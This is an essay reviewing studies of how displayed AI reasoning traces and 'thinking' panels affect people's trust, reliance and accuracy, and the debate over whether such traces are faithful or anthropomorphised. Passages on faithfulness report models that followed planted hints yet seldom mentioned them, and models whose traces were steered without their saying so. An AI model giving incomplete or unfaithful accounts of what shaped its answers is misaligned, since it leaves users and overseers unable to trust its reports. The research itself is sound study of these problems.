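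The design made such disappointment likely, because the suggestion stayed short and plain whatever the panel had led people to expect. *When a Chatbot Disappoints You* reports a related experiment on social support that varied whether a chatbot was labeled an expert and whether its feedback was generic or responded to what the user had said. Responsive feedback improved people's evaluation of the chatbot. More modest wording may also help. *Chatbot Agents Displaying Non-factive Reasoning Enhance Expectation Confirmation* (Göldi and Rietsche, 2024) reports three studies, with 280 people in total, in which users were more likely to feel a chatbot had met their expectations when it presented its reasoning as belief rather than knowledge. Saying "I believe the user wants..." commits the chatbot to less than promising expert guidance does, but it also attributes a belief to the machine.

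Some people objected to the sympathy itself. One wrote that the chatbot "tried to express sympathy and connect with me, but it felt fake", and others called it "patronizing" or "weird". Seitz argues in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* that expressions of felt empathy can have this effect because they seem inauthentic. The panels described the chatbot only as aiming to be supportive, not as feeling anything, but some people still objected.

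The most worrying comment came from a participant in the expertise group, who liked seeing the chatbot's "thoughts" because they "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The chatbot's suggestion came from the same prompt used for the group without a panel, so the text about reliable knowledge gave this person no information about where the advice came from. Cox and colleagues did not check whether the advice was good, and testing whether people accept wrong answers more readily when they see such thoughts requires a different experiment.

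### Six words of inner life

A second experiment separates the effect of showing the text from the effect of generating it. In *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025) asked 188 people to spend five to ten minutes telling a chatbot about a difficult situation with another person. Before each reply, the model (GPT-4o-mini) wrote an "inner thought" of at most six words, such as "That makes me feel frustrated". It did this for everyone, but only half saw the thoughts, in a field near the input box. The others saw only a pulsing icon.

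The model wrote the thought and then the reply in a single output, so the thought could influence the reply in both groups. Displaying the thought added only about one second of waiting. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of seeing the thought better than the one with the five-second panel.

The median empathy score was 74.0 with the thoughts on view and 64.5 without them (p = 0.022). Scores on both subscales were also higher. The researchers describe this as a 14.7% increase, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person who saw the thoughts would give a higher score than one who did not about 60% of the time. They acknowledge that the effect is small and that they did not correct for multiple tests. Gender and topic made about as much difference, with higher scores from women and from people who had chosen a more emotionally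 challenging topic. Participants who saw the thoughts did not write significantly more or talk for significantly longer.

Schmidmaier and colleagues did not ask participants how they interpreted the thoughts. Some may have taken "That makes me feel frustrated" as a report of a feeling, others as a polite formula, and a few may not have noticed it. The higher scores don't show which. The researchers recommend that designers present such a display as a feature, not as evidence of consciousness, and avoid language that claims actual emotional states. But in their own study, they prompted the model to write in the first person, with "I feel..." as a suggested opening and "That makes me sad" as an example.

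## Judging an answer with the model's reasoning on view

To test whether a model's "thoughts" lead people to accept bad advice, researchers need questions with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific because such people can follow a solution but usually can't produce one.

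Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied at random. The researchers wanted participants to be unable to check the answers, but could not rule out that some knew how to solve a problem or looked it up.

Participants were in five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw R1's raw trace, and a third also saw a summary of that trace by GPT-4o-mini. The last two groups saw text that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after the answer was produced. One of them saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

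The raw traces read much like a person working through a problem aloud. In one, R1 evaluates an integral using a symmetry rule, writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?", and derives the rule again before continuing.

### False trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a user judged correct:

false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct)

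| Shown with the answer | Judged correct (%) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3 | 47.3 |
| Raw trace | 64.5 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3 | 40.9 |

Since half the answers were wrong, someone who guessed would have a false trust of about 50%. In Palod and colleagues' results, false trust was highest among participants who saw only the answer, and lower with every kind of explanation. This contradicts their introduction, where they write that traces and after-the-fact arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In a footnote, they attribute the high false trust without explanations to the participants' limited knowledge.

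The measure also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If a share e of its answers are wrong, and users accept a share W of the wrong answers and a share R of the right ones, then

false trust = eW / (eW + (1 − e)R)

People who saw the raw trace accepted 54% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones. Half the answers were wrong, which gives a false trust of 41.9%, the figure in the table. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the same acceptance rates would give a false trust of about 7%. Readers can therefore use the table to compare the groups, but not to predict how often a product would mislead its users.

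### Does a trace persuade without informing?

The same judgments also yield recall (the share of right answers that people accepted), precision (the share of accepted answers that were right), and accuracy (the share of all judgments that were correct).

| Shown with the answer | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Raw trace | 76.0 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
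| Summary of the trace | 64.6 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 59.1 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Text that did only this would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The table leaves out the acceptance of wrong answers, but it follows from the other figures. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy A is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected:

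A = (R + 1 − W) / 2, so W = R + 1 − 2A

This gives 53% for people who saw only the answer and 55% for those who saw the trace. With the trace, then, acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 76%, while acceptance of wrong answers hardly moved. The paper's direct count of accepted wrong answers is flatter still, at 54.2% without the trace and 54.0% with it. (The two sets of figures apparently cover slightly different numbers of participants.)

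On these numbers, the trace did inform people. It raised their accuracy by almost seven points, exactly as much as arguments for and against did, though Palod and colleagues describe those arguments as the only explanation that genuinely helped. The arguments led people to reject more of the wrong answers, accepting only 47% of them, while the trace led people to accept more of the right ones. The first effect matters more when checking drug doses, where accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

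For such cases, the paper includes F0.5, a score that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. The trace and the two-sided arguments are practically level on this score as well, at 0.608 and 0.606. The paper mistakenly prints 0.589 for the trace, but its own formula gives 0.608.

None of these differences is well established. The statistical tests compare each group only with the one that saw arguments for and against, so they don't compare the trace with the answer alone. Accuracy (p = 0.93) and acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14) did not differ detectably between the trace and the two-sided arguments. A rough calculation from the counts in the appendix suggests that accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher with the trace than with the answer alone, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +17, which is compatible with a large benefit or none.

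The evidence for the two-sided arguments is no stronger. Palod and colleagues report significantly higher accuracy with them than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), but their interval for the simple difference runs from −2.6 to +17.0 points, which includes zero. The significant result comes from a regression whose interval looks too narrow. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.15 for the log odds ratio, but two groups with 192 yes-or-no judgments each can't normally produce one below 0.20. With a standard error of 0.20, the result would no longer be significant.

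### A clear trace and a confusing one

After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the raw traces, the lowest figure of all, and for 83% of the arguments that DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards without any knowledge of how R1 had worked. (Whether the trace itself is a record of how the model worked is a separate dispute.)

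People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% for those who did not. Participants seem to have relied heavily on how helpful they found the trace, which was at best a weak clue to whether the answer was right. The published percentages imply that they found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. The order of the questions makes the link between helpfulness and acceptance hard to interpret, though, because someone who had just rejected an answer might then call its reasoning unhelpful.

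The trace did relatively well where people needed help most. On problems that participants said they could not solve, their judgments were 58.9% accurate with the trace, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 46.7% with the answer alone. On problems they thought they might solve given time, accuracy was highest with the arguments for and against, at 64.0%, compared with 61.7% with the trace and 51.8% with the summary, the lowest of the explanations. These subgroups are small, and the ranking could easily change if the study were repeated.

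### Solving a problem alongside a model

Most people use a chatbot to get something done, and judging its answer is only part of the job. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 559 Americans, who solved ten logic problems of the kind used in the admission test for US law schools. Participants could chat with the AI as much as they liked, but had to consult it at least once per problem. The researchers chose problems on which the models got five out of ten right.

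| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

Showing the full trace lowered participants' scores by about 0.7 of a problem, or half a standard deviation. Both reasoning formats raised trust and enjoyment, measured as how interesting and exciting the system was to use. Every group greatly overestimated its scores, and the gap was largest with the full trace because those participants solved fewer problems but gave themselves the same score as everyone else. Neither format changed how demanding participants found the work.

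The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is the cleaner one, since GPT-5 produced both. With the summary, trust was 0.22 points higher (about 0.3 standard deviations) and enjoyment was 0.58 points higher (a bit under half a standard deviation). Scores did not differ. This comparison is still flawed, because only the summary group rated, after every problem, how useful the reasoning was and whether it matched the answer. Thinking about the reasoning ten times might itself change how someone feels about the system.

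The lower scores with the full trace are harder to interpret. GPT-5 does not release its raw trace, so the researchers used a much smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. It scored as well as GPT-5 on the ten problems, but it may have made different mistakes or written less clearly. People in the full-trace group also saw the reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer, while the summary group saw the summary and answer together.

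Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped, because it gave people a chance to form their own view before they saw the model's. It might also have hurt, because anyone who never pressed it had to work out the model's answer from a long trace and could have got it wrong. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the text's length from the effects of the model or the button.

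Participants' written comments suggest that about 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group relied on the AI as their main source of answers. One of them had "just followed exactly what it suggested". Around 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer first, then compared it with the model's. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one participant asked the model to "dumb it down".

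These results and those from the exam problems leave open how a raw trace affects performance. People who saw a raw trace made better judgments in one study and produced worse solutions in the other, but neither comparison is sound enough to be conclusive. The rise in trust with a summary is better supported, but it was measured by questionnaire, and the scores don't show whether people relied more on wrong answers.

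### When the user knows something the AI does not

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) measured reliance directly in a preregistered hiring experiment. The 752 participants first studied ten past decisions, then decided which of 40 job candidates to hire. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct one.

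For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which had more weight than either of the other two in the formula for the correct decision. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating, so the sensible response was to rely on the AI less.

One group saw no reasoning, another saw a short paragraph, and a third saw three paragraphs that each gave a different reason for the recommendation. The group without reasoning watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" for as long as the short text took to appear. The difference between no reasoning and brief reasoning therefore comes from the text, because the wait and the suggestion of thinking were the same. Cox and colleagues mention no such control.

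With the same information as the AI, people agreed with it in 88.7% of their final decisions without reasoning, 90.0% with the short text and 90.7% with the long one. Once they knew about personality fit, agreement dropped in every group, but it dropped less when reasoning was on view:

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, extra information available | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
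| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

So people who saw reasoning made less use of information that only they had. The differences are statistically significant but modest, though a company that screens thousands of candidates would still notice them. The four-point difference in agreement amounts to less than one extra decision in 20, and the loss in accuracy to about half a decision in 20. Part of that loss may come from a higher starting point, since people who saw reasoning did slightly better in the first round, when following the AI was usually wise.

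Chen and colleagues use "trust" to mean agreement, which is reliance in the sense of acting on the AI's answer, so the effect is more informative than a questionnaire score. For the "reasoning", they had a language model rewrite the reasoning text that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed as first-person reasons for the final decision, which removed any doubts or abandoned ideas. The result is closer to a one-sided argument than to a raw trace, and it may be more persuasive for that reason. Commercial summaries also tidy up the trace, but they don't necessarily remove every sign of doubt.

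### Reasoning with planted mistakes

The studies described so far varied whether people saw the model's reasoning. Other studies have shown reasoning to everyone and varied its quality, which tests whether anyone reads it critically.

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked six factual claims with the help of an AI. Three of the answers came with sound reasoning and three with reasoning that contained a planted flaw. For the question of whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the flawed reasoning first placed the city in California, then noted that it lies on the Atlantic, and still reached the right answer. The researchers also varied whether a sentence at the end expressed certainty, expressed doubt or was left out.

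Participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the last sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% when it expressed doubt. A stock phrase expressing certainty or doubt therefore affected people's decisions at least as much as a mistake in the reasoning did. It made no significant difference whether the text appeared at once, after a delay or only when participants pressed a button, but with about 23 people per format, the study could have detected only a large difference.

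The answers seem to have been right in both versions. If so, people who rejected an answer because of its faulty reasoning were wrong to do so, and the 86% does not measure gullibility. Most adults know where Miami is and can accept the answer whatever reasoning the AI shows. The study also had no group that saw answers without reasoning, so it cannot support the claim in Sun and colleagues' discussion that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing none.

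Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ran a larger test of the same kind with moral questions. They showed each of 800 American crowd workers a picture of a social situation, a short description, an AI's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in other cases the researchers removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

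About 69% of readers noticed a contradiction and 66% an invented detail, but only 39% noticed a missing step. Nearly 16% reported an error when the reasoning was sound. Missing steps are hard to spot because there is no faulty text to notice, and some readers may have thought the step too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were also the most common flaw found in what six models wrote on their own.

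Whether people reported an error also depended on the verdict. For each situation, Park and colleagues had prepared one version in which the AI reached the verdict that the original dataset recorded as correct, and another in which it reached the opposite one. These are the shares of participants who reported an error in the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Verdict matched the dataset | Verdict did not match |
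|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Participants' trust depended more on the verdict than on the quality of the reasoning. They gave an average trust rating of 3.10 out of 7 when contradictory reasoning ended in the expected verdict, and 1.97 when sound reasoning ended in the opposite verdict. Agreement with the verdict correlated so strongly with trust in the system (0.82) that the trust question may have measured little besides agreement.

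The table suggests that people could tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning about equally well whether or not they got the verdict they expected, but were readier to report an error, real or not, when they disliked the conclusion. This differs slightly from Park and colleagues' conclusion that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. Compared with sound reasoning, a contradiction raised the share of people who reported an error by 51 points with the expected verdict and 55 points with the opposite one. The increases were 47 and 51 points for invented details, and 27 and 21 points for missing steps. Suspecting an error because of the conclusion isn't unreasonable, since an argument with an absurd conclusion probably does contain a mistake somewhere.

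The finding on tone needs the same caution. When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "it is evident that", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. These averages appear to include the reasoning chains without flaws, because the average over the flawed chains alone would be about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less likely to report errors, whether or not there were any. It had no detectable effect on agreement or trust.

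### Explanations that need no mind

A reader who accepts an answer because the AI "thought it through" is anthropomorphising. None of the five teams reports how participants rated the system on having a mind, so nobody knows how many reasoned this way. Palod and colleagues speculate that traces convince people by resembling a human expert's steps, but several other explanations fit the results at least as well.

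The simplest explanation is that a worked solution contains evidence. A participant who remembers some calculus can follow an integration step by step and notice where it goes wrong, as they could in a textbook. This would explain why people who saw the trace accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, if that result holds up.

Ease of reading is another possible explanation. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and people tend to take it as a sign that something is true or that they have understood it. Fernandes and colleagues favour this account. In their data, reasoning raised both trust and enjoyment, but when the analysis included both, only enjoyment predicted how much people overestimated their scores. The evidence is weak. The path through enjoyment accounts for about 0.07 standard deviations of overestimation, or roughly a seventh of one problem. People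 rated their enjoyment after estimating their scores, so feeling successful may have made them enjoy the task more. The researchers also did not measure how easy the text was to read, and excitement and novelty are poor substitutes for that measure.

Raw traces also fit this account poorly, because they are hard to read. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, turned traces into interactive diagrams and found that 18 people understood the model's reasoning better, and with less effort, than from the raw text. If ease of reading produced trust, a summary should produce more trust than a full trace, but the two produced the same amount in the law-school problems. The neat arguments written after the fact fit the account much better. Participants found them the most helpful of all the explanations, and accepted the most wrong answers when they saw them.

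Length does not seem to explain much. In the hiring experiment, three paragraphs of reasoning produced practically the same agreement as one, although research on persuasion has often found that longer arguments convince more people. A long text can also suggest effort or thoroughness even to someone who skims it. Because Chen and colleagues made the short version from the same material, their experiment is the best available test of length. However, it covers only texts that a person can read in well under a minute, and a trace of several thousand words might work differently.

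Agreement with the verdict is the best-supported explanation of how readers judge an answer, at least for moral questions, where people already have views. Agreement would matter less for an exam problem that the reader cannot solve. This explanation also doesn't require readers to have a theory of what the AI is, since people judge newspaper columns the same way.

Two comparisons bear on anthropomorphism more directly, although neither was designed to test it. In the exam study, the raw trace contained human-like hesitations and self-corrections, while the argument written afterwards read like a textbook. People accepted 64.5% of the answers with the trace and 66.0% with the textbook-style argument. The trace should have done better if its likeness to human thought were what convinced people, but this is only a hint because the texts differed in many other ways.

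The closing sentences in the fact-checking study are a closer test. One version was "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and another had the AI describe itself as "somewhat hesitant". Both attribute feeling and thinking to the machine, but the first raised trust in the system from 3.76 out of 5, the level with no such sentence, to 3.95, while the second lowered it to 3.55. People evidently responded to how sure the AI sounded, and a confidence percentage might have had the same effect. These studies do not compare first-person wording, such as "I notice that we rejected a similar candidate", with impersonal wording, such as "the records contain a similar candidate, whom the company rejected". In the hiring experiment, the reasoning was in the first person at both lengths, and even the group that saw no reasoning watched a spinner with a message that the AI was thinking.

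## Whether reasoning text shows what readers take it to show

Someone who reads a thinking panel and concludes that the model "thought about it" could mean that the model worked on the problem, that the text shows or influences that work, or that the model experienced something while doing it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. The model cannot have copied the solution, because nobody had one. The essay still puts "reasoning" in quotation marks, but whatever the process is called, it is computation that solves problems. How this computation relates to the visible text is much harder to establish.

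### Driving an answer and describing it

In *State over Tokens* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues compare a reasoning model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person forgets everything that has happened since they came in. In each interval, they can read the board and add a single word. They would write down partial results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and do some sums in their head without writing them down. The notes would be essential to the solution, but an observer reading them would not see all the work and might misinterpret the notes.

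A model is in a similar position because the text so far is all it carries from one token to the next. Text can carry information forward without explaining anything. A program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones, needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute the next one, 42. The list contains results but not the rule that produced them. The program would work equally well if it stored each number with 10 added and subtracted 10 when reading it back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24.

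Researchers call a reasoning text faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the answer. A common test is to put a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models that followed the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). A reasoning text that omits the hint leaves out something that changed the answer, although the steps it does contain may be sound.

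### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can tell which earlier sentences in a reasoning trace a given sentence depends on. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solve 15 easy school maths problems, and split the 30 traces into sentences. To find out whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier one, left the others unchanged, and had the model write the later sentence again. The model always chose the most likely token, so any change came from the deletion, not chance. A language model then rated how similar in meaning the old and new sentences were. Ratings of 2 or less out of 10 counted as a change, ratings of 8 or more counted as no change, and the researchers excluded those in between.

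Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a maths problem, the trace up to the target sentence, and four earlier sentences to choose from. Exactly one of the four changed the target when deleted, and participants also saw how the target would have begun without it.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody reached 50%, and neither a technical education nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was correct for 40% of these. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions because 10 correct answers make 40% and 11 make 44%.) Participants scored 37.8% with DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% with Qwen3, which is below chance.

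In one trace, the model works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?", which looks like doubt about its arithmetic. Participants most often attributed this question to an earlier sentence that calculates the discounted price, but deleting that sentence made no difference. Deleting the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see", made the model skip the question and state the total.

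The same example shows how narrow the test is. The deletion changed the next sentence, but Levy and colleagues did not measure whether it changed the answer. When a model is almost equally likely to continue in two ways, a trivial edit can switch it from one to the other. Deleting a sentence that repeats a fact from the problem may also have little effect only because the model still has the fact in the problem. The sentence just before the target is often the most natural candidate, but readers could not choose it because a model that loses its last sentence may write it again. The study also did not include human notes for comparison, so readers might be just as bad at reconstructing what led a person from one sentence to the next. The experiment is good evidence that people cannot trace local influences in these texts, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solves the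 problem.

### The case against "thinking traces"

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers should stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". The paper covers raw traces, and treats the summaries in commercial products as after-the-fact accounts.

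Kambhampati and colleagues start their argument with training. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 rewarded correct final answers and ignored the content of the text before them. This favours text that helps to produce right answers, whether or not it is a valid argument. Human writing in the training data is enough to explain why R1 writes "hmm" and "wait a minute". When R1 writes "aha", they argue, the only difference at the next step is one more token in the text, whereas something has changed in the mind of a person who says it.

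Their best evidence comes from models trained to solve mazes. R1 writes pages of ambiguous English that can't be checked mechanically, so in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces were logs from A*, a standard search algorithm, and a program can verify every step. One model learned from mazes with the correct logs and solutions. Another learned from the same mazes and solutions, but with each maze paired with the log from a different one.

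A model trained without any traces solved 10.0% of new mazes. The model trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%, although it never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was solving. On a different type of maze, which could contain loops, the model with swapped traces solved 89.1% and the one with correct traces solved 56.2%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the correct-trace model's score to 89.1% as well, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, as one would expect if the reward depended on the answer and not on the trace.

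Trace length was also misleading. On mazes like those in training, it had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the amount of searching that A* needed, but on an unfamiliar type of maze the correlation was 0.02. The researchers also tested the model on 100 grids with no walls around the start and the goal, where the path is trivial. It solved 5 and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. A user who takes a long trace as a sign of a hard problem could therefore be wrong when the problem is easy but unfamiliar to the model.

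Readability also seems to be a poor guide to usefulness. Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments by Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues in which R1's long, meandering traces were the best material for training smaller models, but people found them the hardest to follow. Training on the traces that people understood best produced less accurate models. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats and found that participants preferred plans and breakdowns into subproblems, even though plainer step-by-step traces were better for checking answers.

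The position paper recommends checking the answer itself and not treating the trace as a reason to trust it. It also cites the exam study by Palod and colleagues as evidence that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but the counts in that study show no such increase.

### Evidence that the text does real work

Part of the reply comes from Kambhampati's own group. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, repeated the swap with synthetic school maths problems. They trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. These are the percentages of correct answers:

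| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Correct, but with the beginning scrambled | 99.9 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A program that always answered zero would score about 15%. The swapped traces were useless here, and on the familiar problems they were worse than no trace. So the maze result does not hold for every task, and on the longer problems the model needed text about the problem it was solving.

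The researchers scrambled the tokens in roughly the first fifth of each training trace, and the model did as well as when trained on clean traces. It could evidently use text that no person could follow. Even the model trained only on correct traces became less reliable as a source of explanations. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, and about half of those traces looked fine until compared with the problem.

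Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their models, which have 124 million parameters, to frontier systems. The warning also applies to the maze models, which have about 380 million, although Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning a model with 8 billion. The small maze models also differ from frontier models in that they were never trained on English. A frontier model has learned from an enormous amount of writing in which "therefore" usually introduces a consequence, and it may use the word in much the same way. Training on outcomes could erode that tendency, but experiments on models that never had it can't show whether this happens.

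Intermediate text may help because the model reads its earlier results and builds on them, or simply because the extra tokens give it more computation before it has to answer. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) sets out both explanations and favours the first. Content has to matter for some problems, because a model can do only a limited amount of work per token. If each step needs the result of the one before, the model has to keep those results somewhere. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that, for the most serial tasks of this kind, replacing the trace with text that does not depend on its content reduces accuracy to the level a model can reach without a trace, regardless of how the model was trained. The theorem does not establish which everyday questions are like this.

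Jia and Mu tested for the effect directly. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. When they changed numbers or operations in easy school maths, Google's Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. On harder, multi-step arithmetic, the same kind of error led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. This was their most dramatic comparison, and misleading statements in words led to wrong answers on the same arithmetic problems only 18.6% of the time. But Llama-3.1-8B showed the same general pattern, with written steps mattering more as tasks got harder for the model.

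Levy and colleagues ran their reader experiment on the same set of easy maths problems, where Gemma almost never needed the written steps. This was reasonable because participants had to be able to follow the maths, but it means the experiment tested people's understanding where the text probably matters least.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small model with reasoning training, was a partial exception. Planted errors led it to a wrong answer only 5.1% of the time on easy maths and 16.8% on the hardest set of tasks. It may still have used the text, because a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has read the faulty step and corrected it.

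Larger models also respond to text that someone else puts in their traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted hints into the thinking sections of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. As the title indicates, the hints shaped the answers and the models did not report this. The result supports both camps, because the text influences the answer but the model's account of that influence is unreliable.

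Trace length may also be more informative in large models than in the maze experiments. A 2025 paper by de Varda and colleagues is titled *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, though other researchers have disputed the comparison. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes this use of traces as promising but still developing, and says its validity depends on whether the tokens capture meaningful cognitive computation.

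Readers still cannot see how much each reasoning step influences the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence by restarting small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step of a solution and counting how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and this changed nothing. Later it wrote, in very similar words, that it might have put point A in the wrong place. It had, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step with a substantial effect, but language models that read the text could only partly identify these steps.

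"Wait, let me check that" sometimes introduces a check that corrects the answer, and sometimes it is filler. The reasoning text is informative but incomplete, and it is probably most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. Du and colleagues cite a similar finding by Scott Emmons and others, that reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

### "Thinks" as a description of what something does

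Even if the critics are right that a trace poorly explains how a model reached its answer, it does not follow that the model was not thinking. A person working at a whiteboard is surely thinking, even if their notes are incomplete and in shorthand only they understand. If an unfaithful report ruled out thought, it would also rule out much human thought, because people give poor accounts of their own minds. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how little people's reports of their mental processes can reveal.

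Functionalism, a long-established position in the philosophy of mind, strengthens this reply. Functionalists hold that what makes something a thought is the job it does, much as anything that moves fluid in the right way is a pump, whether it is made of steel or muscle. On this view, a model that stores a partial result, builds on it, finds a mistake and changes its answer is doing at least some of what "thinking" describes, and to that extent the word is literally correct. Dennett's intentional stance leads to a similar conclusion because it justifies attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so predicts its behavior well.

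Critics can answer that someone has to show that the text does this job, and that in the swapped mazes it clearly did not. That is a fair demand, but it has to be settled with evidence from each task, and the evidence from hard arithmetic is quite different from the evidence from mazes. The reply that critics are answering is also about the whole system of model and text. It does not make the sentences in the panel thoughts, just as the words on the whiteboard are not thoughts.

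None of this shows whether a model experiences anything. The experiments measured changes in text and answers that a system could produce with or without experience. A "hmm" isn't evidence of experience, since a model trained on human writing would probably produce it either way. Functionalists disagree about whether their account extends to experience, and those who think it does would still have to say which functions are enough.

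### When seeing thought is a mistake

Researchers can therefore judge a user's attribution of thought only once they know what the user expects. A user who believes that the panel is a complete record of how the model reached its answer is wrong, because traces leave out influences such as hints. In most commercial products, this user is also wrong because the panel shows another model's rewrite of the trace. Users are also mistaken if they conclude that an answer must be reliable because the model wrote "let me check", or that a problem must be hard because the trace is long.

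Other expectations are sound. Someone who says "let it think" before a long calculation, meaning that the answer is more likely to be right if the model writes out the steps, is usually correct. So is someone who distrusts the result of a difficult calculation after spotting a wrong number halfway through. Both make better decisions because they treat the model as a thinker. A user who ignores the wrong number, insisting that the model is only predicting words, anthropomorphizes it less but is worse at predicting what it will do.

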